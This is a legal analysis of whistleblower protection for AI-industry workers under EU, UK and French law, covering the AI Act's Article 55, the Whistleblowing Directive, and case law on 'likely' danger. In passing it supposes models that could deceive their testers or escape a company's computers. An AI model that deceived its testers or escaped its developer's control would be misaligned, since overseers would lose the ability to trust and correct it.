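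The worker needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and that it falls within the Directive's scope. She therefore keeps her protection if she makes a reasonable mistake about the list, though this is less clear in Korea. She may report suspicions, attempts at concealment, and breaches that are "very likely to occur". She may also report on another organisation she deals with through her work, so a contractor who tests a model can report its developer.

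Danger to the public affects only where a whistleblower may take her report. She can go straight to the press if she reasonably believes that a breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, but there must still be a breach.

### Why the EU did not adopt a general test

The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power, and no treaty article gives it power over whistleblowing as such. Legislators therefore had to base the Directive on the EU's powers over particular subjects. Its preamble cites treaty articles on data protection, transport, the internal market and public health, among others. A general-interest test would have covered many matters that the treaties leave mostly to the member states, such as running schools and town halls.

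The EU's limited powers only partly explain the Directive's scope. According to the Council's note, legislators left out worker protection, although the treaties give the EU powers in that field, and only asked the Commission to consider adding it later. *Whistleblowing Directive Published*, in the legal journal eucrim, explains that the Directive covers areas where legislators believed reports would improve enforcement. In a field such as food safety, the EU could presumably have protected reports of dangers that involve no breach of the rules. It required a breach because the Directive's stated purpose is to enforce EU law.

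Member states may extend the scope, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2024)269* (2024), which reviews the national laws, found that a large majority had done so. A few states cover all breaches of EU law, and several cover all breaches, or all serious breaches, of national law that may harm the public interest. These extensions still require a breach, but France's law also protects reports of harm to the general interest.

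### How Article 87 connects the AI Act to the Directive

Under Article 87 of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the Directive "shall apply to the reporting of infringements of this Regulation" and to the protection of people who report them. The version of the Directive in force at the end of 2024, several months after the AI Act became law, does not list the Act in its annex, so the Directive's application to the Act depends on Article 87.

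That is enough for a plain breach of the AI Act, but there is some doubt about evasion. Article 5 of the Directive defines breaches by reference to the areas and acts in Article 2, while Article 87 refers to "infringements". A company could argue that conduct which merely defeats the purpose of the AI Act does not infringe it. Koivula and Koch, in a guide for AI whistleblowers on a website run by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, take the view that attempts to circumvent the letter of the law are reportable. This seems the better reading, since Article 87 applies the Directive as a whole.

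Article 87 took effect on 2 August 2026. The duties on the most capable models had applied since August 2025, so for a year an employee who reported a breach of them had no assured protection. The Commission acknowledged this gap, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*. During that year, an employee could rely on the Directive only if the conduct also breached a law already within its scope, such as one on consumer protection or personal data.

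AIWI, a support organisation for AI whistleblowers that Koch founded, disagreed, arguing in *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) that the Directive already covered the AI Act as a product-safety law. This is doubtful, because the annex covers only those EU safety rules for manufactured products that are listed in a separate regulation, and a model that customers use online is not a typical manufactured product. The argument could still matter to someone who suffered retaliation for a report made before August 2026.

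The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models. On 2 August 2026, it gained formal powers to investigate their developers and enforce the AI Act's rules against them, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

### Article 55: a broad duty inside a listed law

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can perform many different tasks. The AI Act places some duties on every company that markets such a model in the EU, and additional duties on those whose models have "systemic risk". A systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, be able to spread at scale, and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

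Under Article 55, the provider of such a model (in practice, usually its developer) must:

- evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level that may come from its development, marketing or use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office;
- maintain adequate cybersecurity for the model and the hardware that holds it.

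Suppose a developer's tests show that its new model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. The managers release it anyway, with a filter that the testers have already defeated. The AI Act has no rule against models that are good at virology, but Article 55 requires the company to mitigate the risk. A tester who reasonably believes that it has not done so can report an infringement, and the Directive protects her under Article 87.

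Legislators required companies to look for dangers and reduce them, so a worker can report the neglect of a new danger, such as this one, even if legislators did not foresee it and the list has not changed. A broad duty inside a listed law therefore makes the list work partly like a danger test. The Korean duty to report product defects has a similar but smaller effect.

Unlike a danger test such as the one in Illinois, EU law still requires the tester to have reasonable grounds to think that Article 55 applies to the model and that the company's response falls short of the article's requirements. A model might be frightening even if the company has studied the risk thoroughly and taken every precaution the law could demand. A danger test could protect a warning about that model, but Article 55 probably could not.

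However, Article 55 covers more subjects than most danger tests. If a developer ignored evidence that its model could manipulate voters on a large scale, the danger would not be to anyone's health or physical safety, but it could still be a systemic risk because the definition includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole.

Some of the duties are also easier to apply than the duty to mitigate. Koivula and Koch give the example of an employee who reports that a model with systemic risk lacks the adequate cybersecurity that Article 55 expressly requires. A failure to report a serious incident might be even easier to prove, because it depends less on technical judgment. A worker with several concerns would benefit from including the most concrete one in her report.

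### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, sets out in detail what "assess and mitigate" involves. Signing it is voluntary. A company may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance with Article 55 until official technical standards are available, while a company that does not sign must do so another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

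In that chapter, companies agree to write a framework that sets out in advance how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable, and to go ahead with a model only if its risks meet those criteria. They must look for other risks but always consider these four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation.

The company's framework can be useful evidence for a whistleblower. If it requires a particular safeguard at a certain level of risk and the company releases the model without it, the tester can point to the missing safeguard rather than argue about whether a filter is good enough. She still has to connect her report to Article 55, because breaking a voluntary code is not in itself an infringement of the AI Act.

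The Code's examples of a healthy attitude to risk within a company include telling staff every year about the company's whistleblower policy and not retaliating against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks. The second example refers to risks rather than breaches, so it is a kind of danger test. But it is only an example of good practice in a voluntary code, and a worker who lost her job would probably struggle to sue on it.

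### Models below the threshold

Article 55 applies only to models with systemic risk, and the AI Act uses training computation as a rough way to identify them. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic steps of computer arithmetic). A common estimate of this number is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. By this estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold, while a model with 120 billion parameters trained on the same data takes 1.08 × 10^25, just above it.

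The danger does not rise sharply between those two models. The Commission can designate a smaller model as having systemic risk or change the threshold. Until it acts, an engineer working on the smaller model cannot rely on Article 55. Nor can someone working on a specialised biology model that is not general-purpose, however dangerous it is. The largest developers' main models are probably well above the threshold, so this gap mostly affects smaller companies and specialised tools.

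If a company deliberately split up its training to make the total look smaller, a worker could argue that the company had defeated the purpose of the rules. But a company that found a more efficient way to train an equally capable model would not have evaded the rules.

### Research and internal use

The exclusion for research is a more serious problem for frontier AI. Article 2(8) of the AI Act, in a copy published by the Emerging Technology Observatory, excludes research, testing and development on AI models before a company places them on the market. Article 2(1), as reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), widens the gap. It applies the Act to companies that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing them on the market. If a company builds a powerful model and uses it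 only to write its own code, the Act may never apply to that model.

Koivula and Koch think it is unclear whether workers can report risks that arise only from internal use. The argument that they can starts from Article 55, which expressly includes risks from a model's development. A company can hardly assess those risks properly if it waits until development is over. Under the Code, companies should also assess risks throughout a model's life. This argument is fairly strong for a model on its way to release, but much weaker for one the company plans to use only internally. The Hugging Face incident happened during testing, so a warning about a similar incident could face this uncertainty.

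The Directive closes part of the gap because it covers breaches that are very likely to occur. A tester can report that her company is about to release a model without mitigating its risks, but she cannot argue that a breach is very likely if the company has no plans to release the model.

### Duties that the 2026 Omnibus postponed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed several dates in the AI Act but did not postpone Article 55.

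| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Original list of banned practices | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models, including Article 55 | 2 August 2025 |
| New bans on AI systems that produce intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

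General-purpose models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so a worker reporting on an older model should check when it was released.

The postponement matters more for ordinary AI products. Suppose an employee finds in early 2027 that her company's recruitment software lacks the human oversight that the AI Act will require. This is not yet a breach, and she may not be able to say that one is very likely, because systems already on the market when the duties begin generally have to comply only if the company significantly changes their design. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.) She would have to look for a breach of another listed law, such as data protection law.

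### What counts as adequate mitigation

A company is more likely to say that it considered a serious risk and has adequate safeguards than to admit that it ignored the risk. Legislators can make adequacy a little easier to judge by explaining what it requires, as the Omnibus does for the new ban on intimate images. Safeguards are adequate under that ban if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images, or sufficiently reduce the chance of producing them. Article 55 has no comparable explanation, and there is much less agreement about what the state of the art would be for the risk of losing control of a model.

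The worker does not have to win this argument, because she keeps her protection even if she is honestly mistaken. But she does need reasonable grounds, and a company that has followed the Code will say that no reasonable engineer could have suspected a breach. Test results showing that the safeguards failed would strengthen her case.

Decisions by the AI Office could gradually settle what counts as adequate, but they may come slowly. According to WSGR Data Advisor, the Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" with the company. These may well fix problems, but they will probably not produce many public rulings that a worker could consult before she reports.

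### Gaps in national law

A dismissed worker would usually sue under her own country's whistleblower law, so her protection also depends on how well that country has carried out the Directive. Only Malta, Portugal and Sweden had fully done so by the deadline. The Commission opened proceedings against the other 24 member states for being late, and its 2024 review found many defects in the laws they passed.

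Several of these defects could affect AI staff. Several states left out conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules, which weakens the argument about a company that evades the compute threshold. Several left out reasonable suspicions, likely future breaches or attempts at concealment. A tester who wants to report before a launch needs protection for reports of likely future breaches. Some states also failed to explicitly protect reports to EU institutions, although Article 6(4) of the Directive treats them like reports to national authorities.

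The review also found that several states had not added the acts that joined the annex after 2019, which suggests that some may also fail to add the AI Act. A national law that covers all breaches of EU law includes the AI Act automatically, but one that copies the original annex does not. When Koivula and Koch wrote their guide in 2025, member states had yet to add the AI Act to their whistleblower laws.

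A worker whose national list is out of date could still argue in two ways that she is protected. She normally cannot enforce a directive against a private employer, because a directive binds the member states. But the AI Act is a regulation, which applies directly, so her lawyer could argue that its Article 87 gives her the Directive's protections. She could also argue that national courts must interpret their own law in line with EU law as far as they can. Both arguments are respectable, but she would probably be making them after losing her job.

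The Commission promised a further report by the end of 2026 on whether to extend the Directive to other laws or areas. Adding the AI Act to the annex would remove some of the doubt about evasion, but member states would still have to update their own laws.

### The AI Office's reporting tool

On 24 November 2025, the AI Office opened an online reporting channel for people who work with AI developers. AIWI, which discloses that it advised on the channel's policies, believes it is the first of its kind in the world. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people can report anonymously in any EU language, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the Office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days and to say within fourteen whether it can handle the case.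 Feedback should follow within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

The channel accepts some reports that the Directive does not cover. The launch announcement invited reports on possible breaches of the AI Act and on "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". An engineer could properly use it to report a dangerous model that only her employer uses. Unless the AI Act applies to that model, or she had reasonable grounds to think that it did, the Directive would not protect her if her employer identified her. The Office's confidentiality rules would then be her main defence. AIWI says that three dedicated staff receive all the reports and need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties. But members of a small testing team may be easy to identify from the contents of a report.

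Engineers in California can use the channel too, and the AI Act applies to their employers if they sell models in the EU. But the Directive protects engineers against retaliation only if EU law governs their employment, which is not the case for most of those in California. AIWI suggests that some may qualify for protection under American securities law if their company has materially misled its shareholders, though they would have to follow a separate procedure.

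## The United Kingdom: listed harms, including danger to health or safety

Britain never had to adopt the EU's whistleblower directive because it left the EU before the deadline. It kept its own law, which Parliament passed in 1998 and which took effect in July 1999 as an addition to the Employment Rights Act. The law's list of wrongdoing includes danger to health or safety, so a worker can report a dangerous model without showing that the company has broken a law. The main doubt is how probable the danger has to be.

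### Which entries need a breach of law

Section 43B of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* defines a "qualifying disclosure", the British term for a report on a protected subject. The worker must disclose information that she reasonably believes tends to show at least one of the following (the AI examples are hypothetical):

| Entry | Must someone break a law? | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal offence | Yes | A developer defrauds its investors |
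| Failure to comply with a legal obligation | Yes | A developer misuses personal data in training |
| Miscarriage of justice | No | A faulty AI tool helped to convict an innocent person |
| Danger to health or safety | No | A model can guide a novice through making a virus |
| Damage to the environment | No | A data centre harms a river while keeping within its permit |
| Sexual harassment (since April 2026) | No separate breach | A manager harasses a researcher |
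| Deliberate concealment of any of these | No | Managers delete the results of the virus test |

The entry on legal obligations is an any-law test that covers duties under statutes, contracts and judge-made law. Unlike in Korea and Japan, the breach need not carry a penalty. But a company's own safety policy, or a voluntary promise to a government, is not normally a legal obligation.

The entry on concealment could matter a good deal in AI, where the evidence of danger is often an internal test result. A worker can report that her managers are hiding such a result even if no law requires them to publish it. But the hidden information must itself tend to show one of the other listed matters.

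A worker loses protection if she commits an offence by making the disclosure. An engineer who gives a journalist classified test results may breach the Official Secrets Act 1989, and her disclosure would then not qualify, however serious the danger.

Sexual harassment was the first addition to the list in almost 27 years. Before that, according to the government's factsheet on the *Employment Rights Act 2025*, a worker had to fit a report of harassment under another entry, such as danger to health and safety. The law firm Paris Smith points out in *Whistleblowing Protections* (2026) that harassment can humiliate someone without endangering her health. The addition is evidence that a list of harms needs amending too, though weaker evidence than the Korean annex. Harassment at work already breached equality law, so the entry on legal obligations would usually have covered it, and the amendment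 mainly saved workers from having to work that out.

### The danger entry, word by word

The danger entry covers "any individual" whose health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered".

"Any individual" means that danger to one person is enough, and that person can be the worker herself. In *Fincham v HM Prison Service* (2002), the Employment Appeal Tribunal accepted that a prison employee's statement that she was under pressure and stress could show a danger to her own health. The danger can also be abroad, because section 43B applies wherever the failure occurs. An engineer in London could report a danger to hospital patients in Brazil. Unlike the American wording, the entry does not require the danger to be "substantial and specific".

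*Fincham* suggests that "health or safety" includes mental health, so the entry can cover a chatbot that encourages its users to hurt themselves. It does not cover every harm people fear from AI, so a worker who reported that a model was manipulating voters or entrenching inequality would have to point to a breach of law.

The words "has been, is being or is likely to be" cover past, present and future danger. In *Norbrook Laboratories v Shaw*, a manager at a pharmaceuticals company sent his employer three emails about dangerous winter driving conditions. The appeal tribunal agreed that the emails could together amount to a qualifying disclosure even though they had not all gone to the same person or department, as theHRDIRECTOR reports in *Cumulative effect of emails about dangerous driving conditions amounted to qualifying disclosure*. This could help an AI engineer who sent a test result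 in one message and explained it in another.

The remaining word, "endangered", does not mean "harmed". Shaw's colleagues did not have to crash before he could report the danger.

### What "likely" means

Section 43B does not define "likely". The usual authority is *Kraus v Penna* (2003). Kraus, a consultant, had warned a company planning redundancies that it could breach employment law. The employment tribunal treated his whistleblowing claim as misconceived (CaseMine, *Kraus v. Penna Plc & Anor*), and he lost his appeal. The appeal tribunal held that the information had to tend to show, in the worker's reasonable belief, that a breach was more probable than not, and that a possibility or risk of a breach was not enough.

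This standard could exclude some of the most serious AI warnings. Suppose a company is about to release a model, and a tester thinks there is a 1% chance that it will help someone start an epidemic that kills 10,000 people. On average, that is as bad as an accident certain to kill 100, but the epidemic is far from more probable than not.

The result therefore depends on whether "likely" applies to the harm or to the endangerment. If it applies to the harm, the tester's warning fails, because 1% is less than 50%. If it applies to the endangerment, she needs to believe only that the company will probably expose people to a danger. The release is almost certain, so the remaining question is whether a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths counts as a danger. In ordinary English it surely does, just as passengers on an aircraft with a 1% chance of crashing are in danger.

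The wording supports the second reading. Section 43B refers to health or safety being likely to be "endangered", but to the environment being likely to be "damaged". If Parliament had wanted workers to show that injury was probable, it could have used "damaged" or "harmed" for people as well. The difference is easy to miss, and the *Norbrook* judgment, as reproduced in Employment Cases Update's *Norbrook Laboratories (GB) Ltd v Shaw*, misquotes "endangered" as "damaged" in the danger entry.

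This reading is also compatible with *Kraus*, which concerned the entry on legal obligations. A tribunal could require that endangerment be more probable than not and still protect a warning about a small chance of a very large harm.

A higher court might also relax the *Kraus* standard itself, since "likely" has no fixed meaning in British law:

- In *Re H* (1995), a child protection case, the House of Lords held that harm was "likely" if there was a real possibility of it that could not sensibly be ignored, given how grave the harm would be.
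- In *SCA Packaging v Boyle* (2009), a disability case, the House of Lords took "likely" to mean that something could well happen.
- Elsewhere in the Employment Rights Act, the word sets a higher standard than in *Kraus*. A tribunal can order an employer to keep paying a dismissed whistleblower until trial if her claim is "likely" to succeed, which requires significantly more than a 50% chance, according to the Employment Tribunal's judgment in *Mrs G Wilson v Diageo Scotland Limited*.

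The test in *Re H* would suit AI risks best because it depends partly on how grave the harm is. But *Re H* concerned a court's power to protect a child, and an employer would argue that a whistleblower law serves a different purpose.

Even on the more generous reading of "endangered", some risks are too small to count. Almost every product has some chance of killing someone, so if any chance were enough, the word would exclude nothing. A tribunal would have to decide how likely a catastrophe must be to count as a danger, and neither section 43B nor *Kraus* gives a number.

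The timing of the warning also matters. If the public can already use the model, people are being endangered now and the tester does not need to rely on the word "likely". If the managers have not decided whether to release it, the company can argue that nobody is likely to be exposed. The tester might reply that the model could escape from the company's computers, but she would then need evidence of that danger.

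### Information and reasonable belief

The worker must disclose information, so a bare opinion is not enough. An earlier case, *Cavendish Munro v Geduld* (2009), gave the example of a hospital employee who says that nobody has cleaned the wards for two weeks and that needles were lying around yesterday. That is information, whereas saying only that the hospital is not complying with health and safety requirements is an allegation.

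Some tribunals then treated information and allegations as separate categories. In *Kilraine v Wandsworth* (2018), the Court of Appeal held that a statement can be both, and that it qualifies if it has enough factual content to be capable of tending to show one of the listed matters. Context can supply some of that content. For example, the hospital employee's allegation could qualify if she pointed at the needles while making it. Tribunals still rely on this passage, and the Employment Tribunal quoted it in *Mr David Raw v Force Contracting Services Ltd* (2025).

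An engineer who writes "this model is not safe to release" may therefore have disclosed too little information. If she adds that the model gave usable instructions for making a nerve agent in 14 of 50 trials, she has clearly disclosed information. Forecasts are harder to classify as information. "The next model will probably be able to deceive its testers" is mostly opinion, unless she explains which results make her think so.

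She must also believe that her information tends to show a danger, and that belief must be reasonable. *Weekly issue 912*, from the law firm Thompsons, describes a recent case in which a Mrs Capeling had to satisfy both parts of this test. In *Mr J Hood v Joseph Gallagher Limited Others*, an employment tribunal found that the worker had not made the disclosures he claimed, and that his belief in a danger would have been unreasonable anyway.

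Tribunals judge a worker's belief by what someone with the same knowledge could reasonably think. In *Korashi v Abertawe Bro Morgannwg* (2011), a case about a surgeon, the appeal tribunal said that a belief can be reasonable for a layman but not for an expert with the same facts. AI engineers will usually count as experts. Their expertise gives weight to their interpretation of a test, but a tribunal may also expect them to have noticed an obvious flaw in it. Disagreement among experts should not defeat a claim by itself, because reasonable engineers can interpret the same result differently.

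The danger does not have to be real, as long as the worker reasonably believes it is. In February 2026 the Employment Appeal Tribunal corrected a tribunal on this point in *Elena Bibescu v Clare Jenner Limited t/a Jenner's* (2026). According to Solicitors Journal's *Bibescu v Clare Jenner Limited*, the tribunal had focused almost entirely on the worker's motive and on whether the events had actually happened, when it should have examined whether her belief was reasonable. She won her appeal on lesser forms of retaliation but not on her dismissal, which the tribunal had attributed to poor performance.

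### The public interest condition

Until 2013, workers could use whistleblowing law in purely private disputes. An employment contract creates legal obligations, so an employee could blow the whistle on a breach of her own contract, as *Parkins v Sodexho* (2001) confirmed. Parliament ended this in June 2013 by requiring workers to reasonably believe that their disclosure is in the public interest. It also stopped requiring workers to act in good faith, although bad faith can still reduce their compensation.

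The leading case on the new condition is *Chesterton Global v Nurmohamed* (2017). Nurmohamed, a director at an estate agency, complained that the company was misstating its accounts in a way that reduced the commission of about 100 senior managers, including his own. The Court of Appeal upheld the tribunal's finding that he reasonably believed the disclosure to be in the public interest. A worker must hold this belief when she makes the disclosure, but she can later justify it with reasons she did not have in mind at the time. The public interest need not be her main motive.

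The court identified four relevant factors: how many people the wrongdoing affects, how important the affected interests are, whether the wrongdoing was deliberate, and who the wrongdoer is. The government repeats these factors in its guidance for regulators, *Whistleblowing* (2026), but tribunals need not treat them as a checklist. The Employment Appeal Tribunal was still citing *Chesterton* in *Mr. O. E. Olarewaju v Bupa Care Services Ltd* (2026), the case of a dismissed care assistant.

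The public-interest condition should rarely be a problem for someone who reports that a frontier model could kill people. Many people could be affected, the interest at stake is as important as any, and the developer is usually large and well known. The condition is more of an obstacle to personal grievances. In *Ibrahim v HCA International* (2019), an interpreter at a private hospital complained about false rumours that he had breached patients' confidentiality (Littleton Chambers, 2020). His claim failed because his concern had been to clear his own name. An AI researcher who complained only that the company had withheld her shares could fail for a similar reason.

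### The general duty in the Health and Safety at Work Act

The Joint Committee on Human Rights calls British law on AI "patchy and confused" in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), and the UK has no equivalent of Article 55 of the EU's AI Act. However, section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 places a general duty on every employer to conduct its business so that, as far as is reasonably practicable, it does not expose people outside its workforce to risks to their health or safety. Breaching this duty is a crime, so a report of a breach could come under the entries on crimes and legal obligations as well as the entry on danger to health or safety.

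The courts have given section 3 a broad meaning. In a 1993 case, inspectors had found that the Science Museum in London was not properly controlling legionnaires' disease bacteria in its cooling system. The museum argued that the prosecution had to prove that the bacteria had escaped to where the public could inhale them. The Court of Appeal disagreed, because "risks" means the possibility of danger. The duty also applies outside industrial premises. In 2007 a jury convicted London's Metropolitan Police under section 3 over the operation in which officers shot Jean Charles de Menezes, an innocent man they had mistaken for a suicide bomber.

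The same reasoning could plausibly extend from a police operation to the release of an AI model, because developing and releasing models is how a developer conducts its business. If a model gives dangerous help to its users, the release arguably exposes the public to a risk. The company would then have to prove that it had done everything reasonably practicable, which traditionally means taking every precaution unless the burden of doing so is grossly disproportionate to the risk. That defence might fail if a better filter would have delayed the release by only a month.

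Section 3 could apply even where Article 55 does not. It has no compute threshold and no exclusion for research, so it could cover a dangerous model that a company uses only internally. However, it is limited to health and safety.

This use of section 3 faces serious objections. A developer could argue that the risk comes from the criminal who misuses the model, not from how the company conducts its business. This argument would be more persuasive if the company had published the model for anyone to download than if it ran the model on its own servers and answered each request. It is also uncertain how far section 3 would apply to a model developed in California, or to risks for people outside Britain. Section 3 would more naturally cover Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, than most of its American competitors.

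Under *Babula v Waltham Forest College* (2007), a whistleblower does not have to win these arguments. Babula, a college lecturer, heard from his students that a previous teacher had divided the class by religion and wished for an attack on London like that of 11 September 2001. He reported this as a crime. The college argued that he had no claim because inciting religious hatred was not yet an offence. The Court of Appeal held that the law could protect him even if he was wrong about the offence, as long as his belief was reasonable. It overruled the part of *Kraus* that required the legal obligation to exist, but left the ruling on "likely" in place.

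A tester who reasonably believes that section 3 covers the release could therefore rely on it even if a court later decided otherwise. She might also avoid the problem with "likely", because exposing people to a risk is itself the breach. Once the model is in use, her information tends to show that the company is already breaking the law.

She does have to believe that the company is breaching a legal obligation, and a tribunal will ask which one. In *Eiger Securities v Korshunova* (2016), the appeal tribunal held that it was not enough for a worker to think that conduct was morally wrong or contrary to guidance. She need not cite the section of the law in her report if the nature of her concern is obvious. But if she never thought about the law, her lawyers cannot attribute that belief to her afterwards, and she would have to rely on the entry for danger to health or safety.

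The law also does not protect a worker who breaks rules to prove her point. In *Bolton School v Evans* (2006), a teacher who thought his school's new computer system was insecure hacked into it to prove it. The Court of Appeal held that the school had disciplined him for the hacking, not for the disclosure. An AI engineer who ran a dangerous test without permission could face the same argument.

### Breaches of foreign AI laws

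The entry on legal obligations also covers breaches of foreign law, because section 43B applies whether the relevant law is "that of the United Kingdom or of any other country or territory". An engineer in London can therefore report that her employer is breaching Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, provided that the Act applies to the company. This does not require Britain to pass its own AI law or add the EU's to any list.

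In this respect she may be better off than an engineer in an EU country that has not yet updated its whistleblower law. But British law would protect her most easily if she reported to her employer. If she went straight to the AI Office in Brussels, she would probably have to meet the stricter conditions for reports to outside recipients. She would also still face the limits of Article 55, such as the doubt about models used only internally.

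### The 2026 consultation

The appeal cases that guide British tribunals involve redundancies, winter roads, hospital wards and an estate agent's accounts. One employment tribunal's ruling does not bind another, so only the Employment Appeal Tribunal or a higher court can settle how these cases apply to a warning about an AI model. Parliament could act sooner by changing the list of harms.

Campaigners and individual MPs have promoted reform for years. The government commissioned an independent review in 2023 and published its findings in July 2025, according to Slaughter and May's *Whistleblowing Reform* (2026). In a written answer in April 2026, a minister promised a consultation for the summer (Parallel Parliament, *Disclosure of Information*, 2026). The consultation opened on 12 October and closes on 8 January 2027 (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, *Whistleblowing*,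 2026). The government expects to respond in 2027, according to Littler Mendelson's *UK Government Launches Consultation On Whistleblowing Reform* (2026), so the present list will apply for some time yet.

The consultation refers to frontier AI by name. It mentions possible risks to public safety, national security and the security and resilience of critical infrastructure, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood (*The UK Government's New Consultation On Whistleblowing*, 2026). The government is asking whether the existing categories cover these risks (Withers, *The UK Government Consults On Potential Changes To Whistleblowing Law*, 2026). It has not proposed any wording. The law firm Howard Kennedy (*Whistleblowing*, 2026) describes the existing categories as already broad, but reports that the consultation highlights AI risks as an area that might need a specific addition.

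A new entry for public safety would mostly repeat the entry on danger to health or safety, but new entries for the other two subjects would add more. If a foreign state could easily steal a model from its developer, that might threaten national security without yet endangering any individual. An attack on a payments network could cause chaos without hurting anyone. In both cases, a worker currently has to look for a breach of law, such as inadequate security for personal data.

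How any new entry describes the likelihood of harm may matter as much as its subject. If Parliament protected reports that national security "is likely to be damaged", a worker who feared a 5% chance of disaster would probably fail under *Kraus*. An entry for information tending to show "a serious risk" to national security would avoid that problem. Parliament could also settle the argument about "likely" in the entry on danger to health or safety by making the same change there, without mentioning AI.

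The government intends to keep the public interest condition, perhaps with clearer guidance. But it is considering an easier test for reports to regulators and other "prescribed persons", the outside bodies it has approved to receive disclosures. A worker who reports to one must now reasonably believe that her information and any allegation in it are "substantially true". Reporting to her employer requires no such belief. The stricter test is awkward for a worker who reports an early warning sign, because she may believe that the test results are true but be much less sure of the conclusion she draws from them.

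She may also struggle to find the right regulator. There are more than 90 prescribed persons, but none specifically for the technology sector, according to Grant Thornton's *Speaking up on the whistleblowing framework*. The Health and Safety Executive and the Information Commissioner can receive reports within their own fields. Some campaigners want a central Office of the Whistleblower that would pass each report to the right body. Withers says the government's initial view is that such an office is unnecessary, and that it has asked whether an AI-assisted tool for finding the right regulator would be more proportionate.

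## France and the European Court of Human Rights: harm to the general interest

Unlike a British worker, a French worker can report that a model is manipulating voters without having to find a breach of law. French law protects reports of any threat or harm to the general interest, without specifying which kinds of harm count. The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights, takes a similarly broad view. In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), it ruled for a man who had leaked documents about lawful tax practices.

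### The French definition

The French rules are in Sapin II, an anti-corruption law of December 2016, and Parliament rewrote their central definition in 2022. Under Article 6, as printed in the Journal officiel's *Loi n° 2022-401 du 21 mars 2022* (2022), a whistleblower is a person who reports or discloses, in good faith and without direct financial compensation, information about:

- a crime, serious or less serious;
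- a threat or harm to the general interest;
- a breach of French law or regulations, EU law or an international commitment that France has ratified, or an attempt to conceal such a breach.

The entries on crimes and breaches amount to an any-law test, so the general-interest entry matters mainly when nobody has broken a law, as in the battery warehouse example.

Article 6 does not require a threat to be "likely", as British law does, or "substantial and specific", as Illinois law does. A tester who sees a 1% chance that a model will help someone start an epidemic could reasonably call that a threat. The definition also avoids the gaps in the EU's AI Act for smaller models and internal use.

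Under Article 8, internal reports concern facts that have occurred or are "very likely" to occur in the organisation. An employer could object that an epidemic is not very likely. The tester's best answer would be that she is reporting facts that already exist, namely the test results and the decision to release the model. The paragraph on reports to outside authorities does not include the words "very likely".

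### What the 2022 amendment removed

The 2016 definition was narrower. The old text, quoted in a document from the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of Parliament, required a threat or harm to be "serious" and a breach of law to be both serious and obvious. The whistleblower had to be disinterested and to have personal knowledge of the facts. The amendment removed the conditions about seriousness and replaced disinterestedness with the ban on direct payment. According to Ucanss, an employers' body in the social security system, personal knowledge is now necessary only for information obtained outside work. An engineer can therefore report a test result that she heard about from a colleague.

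Some of the old seriousness requirement has survived through interpretation. The Défenseur des droits (Defender of Rights) is an independent authority that advises and defends whistleblowers. In *La protection des lanceurs d'alerte en France* (2024), it says the law still does not cover mere dysfunctions, such as an inefficient division of tasks or poor communication within a company, unless they are serious enough to amount to a threat or harm. This limit is sensible, since almost any complaint about management could otherwise qualify, but it leaves workers to judge whether a problem is serious enough. Giving a safety team too little time for testing might be a mere dysfunction at a company that makes a translation tool, but it would look more like a threat at a company about to release a model that could help people make weapons.

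### Good faith, payment and secrets

The good-faith condition mostly concerns honesty. The Cour de cassation, the highest court for employment disputes in the private sector, has held that a worker acts in bad faith only if she knows that her allegations are false, not merely if they are unproven. But courts sometimes infer this knowledge from how she makes the allegations, for example if she deliberately exaggerates or gives no details. The Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, found no good faith in an employee who had made sweeping and extravagant accusations as part of a campaign against his former manager and never supplied any facts. An AI engineer who reports that her company is endangering all of humanity would therefore be wise to include supporting evidence, such as test results.

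The ban on direct payment would exclude someone who sold test results to a newspaper, but not obviously someone who later earned money from telling the story. The Défenseur des droits' *La protection des lanceurs d'alerte en France* (2026) describes a related case, that of a writer who had published a book of whistleblowers' testimony. The Défenseur recognised him as a "facilitator", a person whom the law protects for helping a whistleblower, even though the book had brought him income, because profit was not his motive.

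Article 6 excludes information covered by five kinds of secrecy: national defence secrets, medical confidentiality, judges' deliberations, criminal investigations, and lawyers' professional secrecy. It does not exclude trade secrets. For AI staff, the defence exclusion probably matters most. If a developer tests a model for the armed forces and the results are classified, the law does not protect an engineer who reveals them, however serious the danger.

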